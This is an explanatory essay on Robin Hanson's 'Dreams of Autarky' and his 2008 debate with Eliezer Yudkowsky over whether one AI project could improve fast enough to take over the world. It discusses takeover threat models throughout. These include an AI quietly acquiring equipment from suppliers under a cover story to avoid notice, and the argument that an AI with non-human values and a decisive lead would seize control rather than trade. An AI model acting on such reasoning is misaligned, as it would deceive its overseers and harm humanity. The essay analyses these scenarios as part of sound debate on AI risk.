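# Robin Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky" and the debate over one AI project taking over the world

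## Hanson's argument, 1999 to November 2008

In his essay "Dreams of Autarky," the economist Robin Hanson argues that people who think about future technology overrate self-sufficiency. He wrote it in 1999 and revised it in 2001. In November 2008 he posted excerpts on the blog Overcoming Bias during a long debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky over whether one small group, or its AI, could improve so fast that it came to dominate the world. Such a takeover requires a group that can manage without everyone else, and Hanson thought he could explain why so many futurists found that easy to imagine.

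In the usual version of the story, as Steven Byrnes (2025) describes it in *Foom & Doom 1*, a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. The system needs very little computing hardware and gets there by repeatedly improving itself. Byrnes names Yudkowsky as the story's main advocate. The debaters called such a fast, local rise "foom". In a November 2008 comment, Yudkowsky framed the question as whether "a brain in a box in a basement" could do this relative to human society. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit where Yudkowsky was by then a research fellow, later published the posts and comments as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson was by then an associate professor at George Mason University.

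The dispute uses two economic terms. Under a division of labor, people, firms and regions each specialize in a few things and exchange what they make. Autarky means that a person or country produces what it needs and does not trade. Real economies lie between the two, and over the last few centuries they have moved far from autarky.

### From a mailing list to a blog

The text began as *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), a message that Hanson sent to an internet mailing list on September 9, 1999. He listed several popular visions of the future and observed that all assumed an unusual degree of independence. The replies shaped what came later. David Blenkinsop (1999), in *Re: Dreams of Autarky*, objected the next day that the message did not prove that a takeover through technology was impossible. He compared such a takeover to a coup, in which someone seizes the few connections that control an army.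 He also imagined a person a century earlier who feared that radio would let some empire conquer the world, and therefore predicted that radio would be slow to arrive. He thought that fear of what a technology might do to interdependence is no guide to whether engineers can build it.

On September 17, 1999, Hanson replied that a coup differs from the takeover story. People have feared coups since ancient times and watch for them, but the takeover story assumes that few people would notice a sudden technical advance or be able to stop it. He found the fear of such a takeover hard to take seriously and wanted to explain why other people's intuitions differed so much from his.

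Yudkowsky (1999) replied on the list the same day that a sudden takeover would require at least a small country, a very large laboratory or, more likely, a large country. He wrote that a small laboratory would not be enough unless AI could already do part of the design work by the time someone learned to build things atom by atom. Hanson (1999) replied "Fair enough" within hours and revised the essay, which now refers to a small country or large corporation. The two men were then fairly close on size, but they later disagreed about the exception Yudkowsky had made for AI.

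Hanson cut the longer essay heavily for the excerpts he posted on the blog on November 27, 2008. They included his diagnosis of futurists and the assumptions behind a takeover, but omitted his growth figures, his estimates of manufacturing costs, and his admission that self-sufficiency is physically possible.

### The argument and its two conditions

In its full form, Hanson's essay contains roughly the following argument:

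1. Human minds evolved in small tribes that produced nearly everything they used.
2. Over the last few thousand years, and above all the last few centuries, people grew rich by specializing and by trading over ever longer distances.
3. Most people have not absorbed this change.
4. Futurists share the blind spot, so they picture future factories, programs and colonies as something like the old tribe, needing little from outside.
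5. Technology makes small isolated groups more capable, but it does the same for small connected groups, and the connected ones stay far ahead.
6. Future software, factories and colonies will therefore depend on the rest of the world much more than futurists expect.

Hanson offers little support for the psychological part of this argument. His main evidence that people underrate interdependence is their willingness to restrict trade between nations without seeing how much of their wealth depends on it. That may well be true of voters, but it is weak evidence about the particular people who worry about AI.

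The economic part is stronger. Hanson writes that the gains from specialization vastly outweigh the seemingly extravagant cost of moving goods and parts around the world, partly because specialists who work near each other are far better at improving their specialty. He adds that when regions were cut off from one another, the smaller ones grew more slowly. Computer chips are his modern example. Each reduction in size is harder to design than the last, but the industry keeps making chips smaller because a richer world can spend more on the problem.

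Hanson's name for a takeover by one group was a "local singularity", meaning a sudden burst of technological growth confined to that group. Versions differ over whether the burst comes from AI, from nanotechnology or from something else. He argued that all of them assume a technology that is both very powerful and autonomous, and he spelled the assumption out as two conditions:

- Progress in the technology depends only on advances in that same area, which a small group can keep producing at will.
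- Great progress in that area alone is enough to let the group take over the world.

Hanson added that no technology had so far met this description. Since a takeover needs both conditions, a sceptic only has to defeat one.

The first condition is about innovation, where Hanson's case is weaker than his examples of trade in goods might suggest. Chris Hibbert (2000) pointed out to Hanson that people depend on one another for inventions and discoveries as well as for products, and thought the essay gave this too little emphasis. Hanson (2000) replied that he had stressed it less because the case there "isn't quite as strong", though he still called it reasonably strong. This concession seems important because a project that buys its food and electricity from outside can still satisfy the first condition, as long as it makes its own discoveries.

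### Nanofactories and humanlike software

The essay's most detailed example is the nanofactory, a hypothetical small machine that builds almost any product, including copies of itself, atom by atom. Eric Drexler, who popularized the idea, first described bacteria-like devices that could reproduce, roam the landscape and turn what they found into food. He later favored a refrigerator-sized factory whose owner would supply a few standard chemicals and a design, much as a computer's owner supplies a program. Most of today's plants, mines, dumps and transport lines would then no longer be needed.

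Hanson's objection starts with the cost of manufacturing, which was about 15% of GDP when he wrote the essay. The physical capital for it, such as machines and buildings, cost about 5% of GDP. Control over individual atoms could directly make only this capital cheap. Even if the capital became free, the saving would be roughly one year's growth in a world economy that doubles every fifteen years. To make the rest of manufacturing cheap, someone would also have to automate the whole process inside one device, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors. Hanson thought this would require AI far more advanced than any that existed.

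The calculation is a good answer to anyone who expects atomic precision to transform the economy by itself, but a weaker answer to fears of a takeover. A share of GDP measures what a cheaper input is worth to the current economy. It does not limit what one group could do with factories that copy themselves, which is what worried Yudkowsky.

Hanson's second major example is Turing-test AI, software that can pass for a person in conversation. He saw the economy of his day as storing knowledge in small pieces of software and in human workers. The software is cheap to run and copy, but it depends on its surroundings and is expensive to adapt when they change. Workers are expensive, but employers value them because broad common sense lets them adapt. Firms therefore used machines for calculation and people for general knowledge. A program with common sense would combine the low cost of software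 with the adaptability of workers, and it would depend on its context far less than any software yet written.

Hanson accepted that engineers might get there by copying a particular human brain into software, but he called the near-term prospects of other methods "not encouraging". He suggested that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before anyone bothered to build a single program that could pass the test. The language models of the 2020s have not borne out this forecast. The essay also covers space colonies, crypto credentials (digital identities that keep a person's dealings separate) and private law, under which people would choose the legal rules for their interactions.

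### How fast a lone project would have to grow

Hanson estimated that the world economy had doubled about every 200,000 years before farming, every thousand years between farming and industry, and every fifteen years in the century or so before he wrote. A further acceleration did not seem crazy to him, but he doubted that such rapid growth would be confined to one place.

A simple calculation, which is not Hanson's and does not come from the debate, shows what such growth would involve. Suppose a group produces a share *s* of world output and doubles its own output every *d* years, while world output doubles every 15 years. The group must gain log2(1/*s*) doublings on the world, and each year it gains 1/*d* − 1/15 of a doubling. It therefore catches up after

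log2(1/*s*) / (1/*d* − 1/15) years.

For a group that starts with one ten-thousandth of world output, the results are as follows.

| The group's doubling time | Time to match world output |
|---|---|
| 10 years | about 400 years |
| 5 years | about 100 years |
| 1 year | about 14 years |
| 1 month | about 13 months |

Starting size matters relatively little. With a doubling time of one year, a group a hundred times smaller needs about 21 years instead of 14. The outcome depends almost entirely on the doubling time and on whether the group can sustain it for more than thirteen doublings while anything it still buys from outside improves only at the world's pace. Matching world output is also only a rough proxy for taking over, since a group with a decisive weapon would need much less. Yudkowsky raised this possibility in 1999, suggesting that even crude nanotechnology could conquer most countries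 if it could get past their security and set off small explosions in precisely chosen places. Hanson thought this vastly underestimated the difficulty.

The other quantity in the formula is the growth rate of everyone else. In a June post, *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) drew on past jumps in growth to suggest that the whole economy might double every week to every month after the next one. If the world speeds up along with the leading group, the gap between the two rates shrinks and the group may never catch up. Hanson expected this partly because the advantage of going first seemed to have fallen with each transition. Information now spreads more easily, so latecomers can copy an innovation before its owners displace them. Interdependent groups also find it harder to displace one another. Britain, for instance, started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to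 the rest of Western Europe.

According to Kaj Sotala's summary in Hanson and Yudkowsky, invading farmers seem to have supplied about 20 to 50% of the population in Europe, Africa and Bali after farming arrived, and the earlier inhabitants supplied the rest. The summary also reports that Western Europeans of 1500 increased their share of the world's descendants by less than a factor of 2.5 by starting the Industrial Revolution. Counting descendants probably makes the industrial transition look gentler than it was, since European states ruled much of the world for a time without replacing its people. Hanson acknowledged that Europe gained more in GDP. Still, the gains went to a large region whose parts traded with and learned from one another, and no single city or firm took them all.

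### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

On November 12, 2008, two weeks before he posted the excerpts, Hanson raised a similar doubt in the form of an investment proposal. He wrote that one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first when improving the second. These relations can form loops, and if a loop is short and the aid is strong, the tools in it may improve together very quickly. Such bursts usually run out, and by Hanson's count, at most three in human history had changed the growth rate of the world economy.

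UberTool is an imaginary company that believes it has found another such set of tools. It plans to spend millions improving them, sell at most a few minor patents, and keep the main advances for its own developers. It will stay closed until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that the company had even a tiny chance.

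The next day Hanson proposed a real case as a test. Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer, had argued in a 1962 paper that computers could form this kind of rapidly improving set of tools. He then led a team that spent years building them. His laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute had 50 people at its peak, according to the Computer History Museum. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email to about a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart never proposed to take over the world, as Hanson noted, but few groups have understood so early, and in so much detail, where a major technology was going.

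Hanson (2008) described what happened to Engelbart's team in *Friendly Teams* on November 15. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, having displaced almost nothing. Its tools did not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He then asked why anyone who finds the UberTool story unreasonable should believe the story about a small team of AI minds, or a single mind.

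This is one case, and the loss of funding complicates it somewhat. It counts against the idea that foresight and an early lead are enough, and it suggests that computing tools of the 1960s failed Hanson's first condition. It is weaker evidence about AI, because Engelbart's tools helped people have insights but could not have any themselves. The small improvements therefore had to come from many people. An AI that could produce such improvements itself would be in a different position, as Yudkowsky soon argued.

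### What kind of argument it is

Hanson opened the essay by observing that many well-informed people expect only modest change, and that futurists tend to dismiss them as biased. Since these people can say the same about futurists, he thought futurists should first look hard for their own biases, and he offered the dream of autarky as one.

That is a reasonable way to begin, but showing that a belief comes from bias doesn't show that it is false. Someone might expect a lone project to take over because their mind is built for tribal life, and still be right. Economists can be biased too, since one who has spent a career studying the gains from trade may be slow to notice a technology that reduces them.

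The rest of the essay predicts what people will choose. Hanson wrote that high levels of autarky "are not physically impossible," and he thought the real question was whether people will think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. He observed that people fantasize about leaving the rat race for a tropical island, but very few ever go. This argument seems persuasive for space colonies and utopian communities, because they fail if hardly anyone wants to join.

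A takeover is different because only one group has to want it, and the prize is far larger than a life of ease. Everyone else's preferences protect them only if connected groups stay ahead. An ambitious project also doesn't have to leave the world economy. Like UberTool, it can keep its best improvements secret while still buying chips and electricity and reading what others publish. It gives up whatever partners would have traded for those secrets, which is probably much less than it would lose through real isolation. So the slow growth of isolated regions is only loose evidence about how such a project would fare.

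## Yudkowsky's case that one project could absorb its supply chain, November and December 2008

Yudkowsky thought that a company like UberTool, which keeps its best tools secret but still benefits from trade by buying everything else, would keep only a small lead. On November 26, 2008, he explained why Engelbart's laboratory had never pulled ahead of the rest of the world. Word processing makes writing easier, but the hard part of writing and inventing happens in the brain, which Engelbart's tools could not improve. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort goes into struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20% would turn out to be 2%.

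The laboratory was also too small, since most of the advances it used came from elsewhere. Yudkowsky calculated that if a group makes 1% of the progress it relies on and becomes 50% more productive, that progress speeds up by only 0.5%. He concluded that a project must itself do nearly everything its progress depends on before it can rise quickly on its own. This closely resembles Hanson's first condition, that progress depends only on advances the group can keep producing. The two men largely agreed about what a lone project would need, but disagreed about whether any technology could provide it.

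Yudkowsky took up that question the next day, November 27, in *Total Nano Domination*. Hanson posted his excerpts from "Dreams of Autarky" the same day, and they come just after Yudkowsky's post in Hanson and Yudkowsky, but the post is not a reply to them. Yudkowsky ended by writing that he expected Hanson to disagree with some part of it, but wasn't sure which.

### What a project gains by doing more in-house

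Yudkowsky's central claim is that a project compounds only the improvements it can apply to its own work, so absorbing more of its supply chain gives it more to improve. A software company, for example, buys chips from a firm like Intel and electricity from a utility, because building its own chip plant and power station would be expensive. As long as it buys these things, its secret tools cannot make the chips faster or the electricity cheaper. Yudkowsky concluded that "as optimizers become more self-swallowing, races between them are more unstable." An optimizer is anything that searches for better designs, such as a company or an AI.

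A simple formula, which does not come from the debate, shows the effect on costs. Suppose that a share *f* of a project's costs is for work it does in-house, that its tools cut the cost of this work *k*-fold, and that outside prices stay the same. Its total cost, as a fraction of what it was before, is then

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*.

| Share of costs in-house | Total cost if in-house costs fall 10-fold | Total cost if they fall 100-fold |
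|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% | about 80% |
| 50% | 55% | about 51% |
| 90% | 19% | about 11% |
| 99% | about 11% | about 2% |

A project that does a fifth of its own work can never get its costs below 80% of their original level by improving its tools. If it does 99% of its own work, a second tenfold improvement still cuts the remaining cost by about four-fifths. A small lead in tools is therefore worth little in today's economy, but it could be worth a great deal to a project that had absorbed its suppliers.

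The formula leaves out two things that matter for a takeover. If the only supplier of a part refuses to sell, that can stop the whole project, even if the part accounts for just 1% of costs. A project that makes all its own goods would also still fail Hanson's first condition if it copied most of its ideas from other people.

### A nanofactory in 1950

Yudkowsky noted that no group or country had ever turned a lead in computing into a lasting lead over the rest of the world. He thought nanotechnology might be different, because a machine that builds things from atoms is surrounded by identical parts. If it can also make solar cells, it can supply its own energy, so its owner might not need to buy materials or power.

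Yudkowsky illustrated the difference by imagining a modern computer sent back to 1950, with plenty of software but no record of later history or science. He guessed that even the Soviets could not use it to conquer the world, because computing depends on chip factories that would not come with the machine. A nanofactory with a library of designs, including fusion generators and surveillance tools, might be enough. It can copy itself, so its owner would not run short of factories. The owner could still fail by developing and applying new designs too slowly.

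The nanofactory example illustrates well why manufacturing matters, but it assumes away much of Hanson's objection, because the owner is simply given a library containing the work of an entire future civilization. A real project would have to produce those designs itself or obtain them from others. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he was not predicting that a nanofactory would appear from nowhere with its library complete.

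He then conceded several points about how nanotechnology would really arrive. If a hundred groups were racing to build self-copying machines and one succeeded a week early, that lead might not be enough. The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had calculated that some machines of this kind could spread across the Earth in two days, but the winner would also need weapons or some other means of governing, and these take a lot of design work. This counts against Hanson's second condition, that progress in the one technology is enough to take over the world.

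Self-replication also comes in degrees. A machine might make 25% or 50% of itself, or 99% and still need one expensive chip from outside. If twenty-five countries are racing and sharing some of their results, there may never be a time when one has self-replication and the others have nothing. By the time one country's machines can copy themselves from whatever materials are at hand, other countries may have machines that can do so from prepared materials, and all the countries would still have their nuclear missiles.

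Debugging would slow things further. Yudkowsky found the assumptions in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* suitably cautious, except that Drexler assumed any part that failed would do so visibly, immediately and without side effects. Programmers already control every bit in a computer, yet it still takes millions of them to make computers do what people want. For these reasons, Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could develop gradually, without any state, let alone a small group, ever gaining a sudden advantage. On nanotechnology alone, his view was fairly close to Hanson's.

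### Absorbing the researchers as well

The concessions depend mostly on human design work being slow. Yudkowsky then asked what happens when a project can automate that work too. He imagined a world that already has advanced nanotechnology, where several states are racing to produce emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. Computers are so powerful that the first emulations run at 10,000 times human speed.

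In one version, a single team gets emulations capable of research a day before its rivals do. In an hour, the emulations do about a year of work, which might bring them to 100,000 times human speed. In the next hour they do about ten years of work, and they might then reach a million. In another version, all the teams have working emulations, and one team discovers a 50% speedup fifty minutes before the others. At 10,000 times human speed, fifty minutes is about a year of work, so the leading team gains half a year of research, in which it may find further improvements of the same size.

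The result depends heavily on how fast computers are when emulations first work. If the emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, a one-day lead would amount to less than fifteen minutes of work. Yudkowsky accepted that slow early emulations would give nobody a special advantage. He also said he didn't really believe in this future and expected somebody to build a dangerous AI first. He meant the race to show how much less stable things become once a project has also absorbed research.

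Hanson asked in a comment whether the scenario assumed very local production, with a factory that could double its output in much less than a day. Yudkowsky answered that it depended less on producing materials than on how much computing power was available when the first emulations arrived. He guessed that one could do a lot with a cubic meter of these advanced computers and a megawatt of electricity. This clarification is important because Hanson's first condition concerns who does the research, not who makes the hardware.

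Yudkowsky gave a mathematical version on December 5, in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. It starts from Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, which he took to happen every eighteen months. He said he did not work at Intel and could not be sure, but he guessed that the doubling time would become nineteen months if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and seventeen if they received sealed computers from 2018. Better computers help engineers only a little, because the engineers still think at the same speed.

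Now suppose that the engineers are emulations running on the chips they design. Let *y* be the research time they have experienced and *t* the time on the calendar, and suppose that chip speed grows as e^*y*. The faster the chips, the more research time the engineers get from each calendar month, so

d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, which gives *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*).

This quantity becomes infinite at the finite date *C*. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the next nine, the next four and a half, and the total never exceeds thirty-six months. Physical limits would stop the process at some point. Yudkowsky called the scenario unrealistic and offered it only to show that running on computers is very different from using them.

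Hanson objected that the model leaves out items that even the simplest growth models usually include. In *Wrapping Up*, two days later, he added that economies usually contain several loops in which one factor speeds up another, yet the total still tends to grow exponentially. For growth to be faster than that, a loop must be much stronger than whatever works against it. The criticism seems right if the equation is treated as a forecast.

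The model also doesn't support a takeover by a lone project. It gives a reason to expect fast growth once machines do the research, but no reason to expect that growth to stay inside one project. To keep the model simple, Yudkowsky put the entire economy on the chips, including the customers and investors, and assumed that robots would speed up at the same rate, so the model describes a whole civilization accelerating together.

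### Automated production and local production

In the comments under Hanson's excerpts, Yudkowsky argued that automating one step of a process brings only a marginal gain if people still do the other steps, because the process cannot run at full speed until all of them are automated. He said the incentive to automate grows with the number of operations. Nobody could make a computer chip if each transistor needed a person to watch it, and DNA sequencing has become more automatic as laboratories do more of it. He expected factories to automate gradually too, with operators looking after larger and larger systems and, in some cases, eventually no longer being needed.

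Hanson agreed that automation would probably rise step by step, but replied that a highly automated factory need not be self-sufficient. Different groups might each automate a different stage of production and ship their products to one another, so a world without factory workers could still have a worldwide division of labor. This is probably his best reply on manufacturing, because it separates automation from self-sufficiency, which the nanofactory combines.

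Yudkowsky answered with an example from computing. The typical computer had its own general processor and graphics chip and did not send hard tasks to distant specialized machines, even though specialized hardware could do many tasks far faster and sending information cost almost nothing. He admitted that this proved nothing. Hanson replied that computing and manufacturing were both old enough to have adapted to their circumstances, and that nobody really knew how future circumstances would change them. Yudkowsky's example is weaker today, because people who use large AI models routinely send their hardest computing tasks to distant data centers full of specialized chips.

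Before the debate, Hanson, in *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, had already treated these possibilities as separate steps, each more radical than the last:

1. Manufacturers can place some atoms where they want them.
2. General-purpose plants replace most specialized ones.
3. Small general plants in or near homes dominate manufacturing, which requires almost complete automation.
4. These plants become so cheap that they usually sit idle, as home computers do.
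5. A plant can copy itself in much less than a year.

Hanson thought the last step very hard, but he accepted that it could give the first company or military power to manage it a large, sudden and destabilizing cost advantage. The size of the advantage would depend on what production had cost just before, and its suddenness on the copying time, the leader's head start and the supply of designs that could exploit the lower cost. So by 2008 Hanson had already granted that self-copying factories could be dangerous in roughly the way Yudkowsky feared, and both agreed that designs might be the bottleneck.

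### Economies of scale and building unnoticed

On December 2, in *Whither Manufacturing?*, Hanson argued against the assumption that production must become local as it becomes more advanced. He thought people had drawn too broad a lesson from the personal computer. In the 1970s many experts had expected everyone to share a few huge machines, because computing was cheaper on them. They overlooked the administrative trouble of sharing, and users eagerly bought small machines that cost more per calculation. Hanson argued that small machines won because the trouble of sharing outweighed the savings, and that in other cases the savings could outweigh the trouble.

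In bulk processing, for example, a plant's output grows with its volume, while the cost of building and running its machinery grows roughly with its surface area. A plant with eight times the volume therefore costs about four times as much, or half as much per unit of output. But large plants have to ship their products further, while small plants can deliver sooner, offer more variety and try out more methods. Regulation, subsidies and weak protection for designs also affect the choice between large and small plants. Manufacturers often don't know exactly how they achieve their quality, and they still depend on expensive, intelligent workers.

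A reader of *Seq Rerun Whither Manufacturing*, a later repost of the essay for discussion, argued that local plants would save time and warehousing. The reader imagined a nanofabrication plant or two in every small city, with licensing fees and regulations keeping them out of garages. On this view, production would move closer to customers but not into one secretive project, and the plants would still use designs from all over the world. Yudkowsky had similarly suggested in a comment on the original post that reconfigurable building blocks would make production more local and design more global.

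Hanson then concluded that the less local manufacturing is, the harder it will be for an AI to build the equipment it needs for a takeover without anyone noticing. Yudkowsky replied that a sufficiently capable AI could buy what it lacked from existing suppliers under a cover story. Hanson answered that this assumed extreme intelligence, because a machine only a week old, with almost no visible dealings with the outside world, would have to know how to build a small industry more powerful than everyone else's combined.

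Hanson's argument here bears on his second condition. He allows that an AI might improve itself without help, and asks how ability inside a computer becomes power outside it. Yudkowsky's reply makes self-sufficiency less necessary, though it doesn't show that the AI would be self-sufficient. A project that can trade without revealing its purpose can use the division of labor until it no longer needs it. Whether that works depends on how closely suppliers and governments are watching, and on how much equipment the project needs. Neither man offered evidence on how much equipment that would be.

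### Whether expecting a winner creates one

Hanson had ended his excerpts by promising that his next post would address the dispute more directly. That post, *Total Tech Wars*, appeared on November 29 and opened with a quotation from Yudkowsky's description of an emulation race. Hanson observed that people can frame any new technology as a war, because some gain more from it than others. If a substantial group believes that its rivals want total victory, it stops sharing and puts everything into winning. The rivals then have good reason to do the same, so the belief is self-fulfilling. He wanted firms developing emulations to seek profits and let themselves depend on one another, as firms do now.

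Hanson conceded part of the scenario. If one group made the last breakthrough in modeling brains when the necessary computers already cost far less than human wages, it could gain enormous wealth. A group that saw itself at war might use that wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage. But Hanson thought people were inclined to see such wars where none existed. Governments had wasted a lot of money on technological races, and they tended to overestimate the advantage of being first.

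Yudkowsky replied that whether one participant can take everything depends on the technology, and he distinguished three kinds of technological landscape:

- **Smooth:** nobody can take everything, even if the participants share nothing.
- **Somewhat steep:** one participant pulls ahead and dominates if they keep their advances to themselves, but not if they share them.
- **With cliffs:** progress is hard to share, or comes in such large jumps that one participant can take over even after everyone has tried to share.

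Yudkowsky wrote that Hanson's self-fulfilling prophecy is possible only in the somewhat steep landscape, because the decision to share settles the outcome only there. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged there and AI belonged in the landscape with cliffs. This division is useful, and with it Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's warning for nanotechnology, but he still had to show that AI belonged where he put it. Hanson told him that calling AI far more winner-take-all than any earlier technology required "a damn good additional argument".

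Yudkowsky also considered an AI that does not share human values and has just gained a decisive lead. He assigned 10 units of value for the AI to sharing technology and trading, and 1,000 to taking over the universe, and concluded that it would take over. The numbers are invented, but the comparison fairly answers the part of Hanson's essay that relies on people preferring the benefits of trade. It does not help establish either of Hanson's two conditions, because it assumes a decisive lead, and an AI with such a lead has already met both.

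In the exchange that followed, Yudkowsky stressed that a project with the option of taking over need not use it to harm anyone. Hanson said that a plan to build an AI that takes over the world still sounded to him like a declaration of war. He compared the AI to a person about to step on an ant. Announcing the plan is dangerous if the person has badly underestimated what the ant can do in return. Likewise, if AIs cannot take over easily, projects that say theirs will could provoke a serious and needless conflict.

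In a comment under *Total Nano Domination*, Yudkowsky had already sketched his reasons for treating AI differently. He argued that an AI could improve the process that improves it, and that there was already more computing power than anyone knew how to use for thinking. He expected a few large insights to open wide gaps between projects, and he thought AIs with different designs would struggle to trade what they had learned. By December 7, Hanson had come to see this last issue as the heart of the dispute. He wrote that if AI developers shared standards and most of what their systems learned, the whole sector might grow very quickly, but it would be hard to imagine one project zooming far ahead of the others.

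## Whether AI projects share what they learn, December 2008 to 2026

Hanson's first condition fails if AI projects depend on one another for their progress. Yudkowsky thought they would not, and gave his main reasons in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality," a post of December 3, 2008, which he and Hanson later reprinted. He argued against a future in which many specialized AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy speeds up together. He attributed this view to Hanson but warned that he might have misunderstood it.

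### Why Yudkowsky expected gains to stay local

Yudkowsky doubted that AIs would be so specialized. A skill like biological research draws on many parts of the mind, so he thought an AI that had it could also learn many other jobs. To him, expecting otherwise was like expecting an economy that could make toasters but not light bulbs.

He also thought AIs would find it hard to trade cognitive content, meaning what an AI has learned rather than the data it learned from. In 2008, the developer of a chess program could get a database of past games, but not what another program had learned from them. Yudkowsky expected difficulty even between two AIs running the same code. If both see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their later thoughts about apples are effectively in different languages. AIs with different designs would have more trouble still. Cheap computing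 also makes trade less attractive, because each AI can do its own learning from the raw data.

Improvements to code are similarly hard to share. An AI can change its own program far more easily than it can adapt the change for a rival built differently. General insights are easier to share, but an AI that can understand one and build it into itself can already do AI research. Yudkowsky pointed out that many such AIs could exist only if none had already taken off. He allowed for exceptions, such as AIs designed to share with others of their kind.

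Finally, he argued that AIs trading improvements with each other would not save humans. Nobody could install the improvements in a biological brain, and even an emulation would be very hard to upgrade, because nobody designed or documented the brain it copies. Economists usually reply that everyone has something worth selling, since even a less productive person is relatively better at some tasks. Yudkowsky answered that employers also have to train and supervise people and check their work, and that a fast AI would not spend what felt like a year explaining an idea to a human in exchange for a slow and probably wrong answer.

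### Hanson's case for convergence

Hanson replied on December 6 in "Shared AI Wins." He wrote that almost every technology first appears in a wide variety of forms and then settles on one that later seems obvious. Steam cars and pneumatic mail, for example, were once serious possibilities. As people learn what works, popular designs become standards and competitors make smaller changes around them. Hanson argued that the AI projects Yudkowsky had in mind were incompatible because visionaries ran them, and that commercial developers try much harder to make their systems compatible. He thought that people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups whose shared standards let improvements accumulate.

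His November 16 post, "Friendliness Factors," had listed economic factors that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. The lead narrows if firms share their gains by buying from one another, if leaks let rivals copy the leader, and if common standards make those leaks more useful. It widens if earlier wins make later ones easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices.

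Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several, including how differently the competitors are designed and "recursivity," the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its own structure. He thought factors like these explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart's laboratory had not. Hanson wasn't sure he understood recursivity, and he saw no reason AIs would gain more from earlier wins than human teams with tools do.

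### The 2023 scoring

The most detailed attempt to check the debate against events is *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. To avoid picking only good or bad predictions, the reviewer used a single document, the debate book, whose material runs from 2008 to 2013. The reviewer kept the predictions on which strong evidence had since appeared, and asked which man's followers would have been more surprised. Five seemed relatively easy to judge:

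| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which comes first, AI or emulations? | AI | Emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, weakly |
| Can AI systems easily exchange what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs converge | Hanson |
| Do one project's improvements help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
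| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |

The reviewer concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that readers who weighted the topics differently could reach anything from a tie to a clear win for him. The last three rows matter most to the question of takeover. Being wrong about Cyc made Hanson somewhat less credible as a judge of AI methods, but AI projects can still share plenty without Cyc.

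Yudkowsky has since claimed that his views fared better than Hanson's. In his view, Hanson's side was surprised by the Go-playing program AlphaGo and its successors. He also says that Hanson expected developers to train AI separately for many domains, whereas the language model GPT-3 had a simple design and generalized widely. The reviewer searched the book for a clear prediction by Yudkowsky that simple designs would generalize and found none. But the toaster argument does imply that capable AIs will be general, and that prediction has held up well. By 2026 developers were using the same models to write software, answer questions and do research. This matters for takeover because one company now trains a system that can do many jobs, whereas Hanson pictured many suppliers each contributing a part.

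The reviewer left open whether the right architecture could replace accumulated human knowledge. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson called it very weak evidence because he had always accepted that narrow tools could improve quickly. Large language models, by contrast, learn from a significant fraction of everything people have written.

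Neither man's position fits language models very well. In "Shared AI Wins," Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture. Developers have come much closer to this than he expected. But he also wrote in the comments that any AI would have to inherit big chunks of humanity's accumulated content. Language models do this by training on text.

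### What AI systems actually exchange

The reviewer supported the verdict on shared content by noting that AI developers had settled on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer. Developers routinely reuse what one network has learned as the starting point for another task, and they can adapt a language model to handle images. They can also average the internal numbers, called weights, of two image generators that share a design and training data, and get a working mixture.

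Several readers thought this verdict should have gone to Yudkowsky. Averaging two models usually works only if they started from the same point and shared their early training. It cannot transfer knowledge between language models that rival companies train separately, and companies mostly train new models from scratch instead of building on old ones. This is a fair objection to the claim that AI systems easily trade their internal representations.

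It seems less damaging to Hanson's economic point, because developers found other ways to transfer knowledge between systems. By 2023, hobbyists were using answers from GPT-4 to train versions of Llama, a smaller model from a different company. Yudkowsky had written that two AIs would need a special language for sharing knowledge, but systems trained on human writing already share a human language. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, come close to the off-the-shelf cognitive content that he said did not exist in 2008.

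The verdict on shared improvements needs a similar qualification. A better transformer would help with speech, text and images, as the reviewer pointed out, so an advance made for one purpose is useful to many projects. But human researchers made most of the improvements behind this verdict, and often published them. Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with changes an AI makes to itself, which this evidence does not test.

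### Computing power, algorithms and the size of projects

Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as capable as a human's. Hanson wrote that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough for people to apply old methods more vigorously. The reviewer sided with Hanson and cited AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network whose developers used graphics chips to train a much larger model than they otherwise could have. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power that developers used for training doubled about every six months.

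More recent evidence partly favors Yudkowsky. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and some of these advanced the frontier.

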